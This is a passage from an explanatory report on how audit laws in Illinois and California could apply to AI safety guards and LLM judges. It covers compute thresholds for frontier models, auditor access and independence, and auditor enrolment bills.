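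The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so training an 8-billion-parameter guard on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.4% of the threshold. Most guards are therefore far too small to qualify. A leading commercial model that serves as an LLM judge may be large enough, but the audit would not measure how accurately it grades text.

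Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* could cover guards indirectly. The act requires developers to publish a framework for limiting catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and a developer may rely on a guard to block such help. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own framework. A developer could pass this check with a weak guard if its framework set no standard for the guard's error rate.

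The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the task, including unredacted versions of published documents. The law doesn't mention activations or queries to the model. To address concerns about secrecy, developers may insist that auditors read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer hires the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

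California has concentrated on the auditors. In September 2026 its governor signed two bills that set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). The legislature had been considering AB 1405 and SB 813 on this subject. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an April 2025 draft of AB 1405 would enrol AI auditors with a state agency and set minimum standards for audits that other state laws require. A March 2026 version would also ban conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure and create a system for reporting misconduct, according to AGORA's machine-written summary, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

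Enrolment rules of this kind could apply to someone who audits guards, but only if another law required the audit. By themselves, they don't give auditors access to a guard or specify who pays. Early drafts of SB 813 proposed a voluntary scheme in which state-approved private bodies would certify AI models. Under such a scheme, auditors would gain access to a guard only after its maker chose certification.
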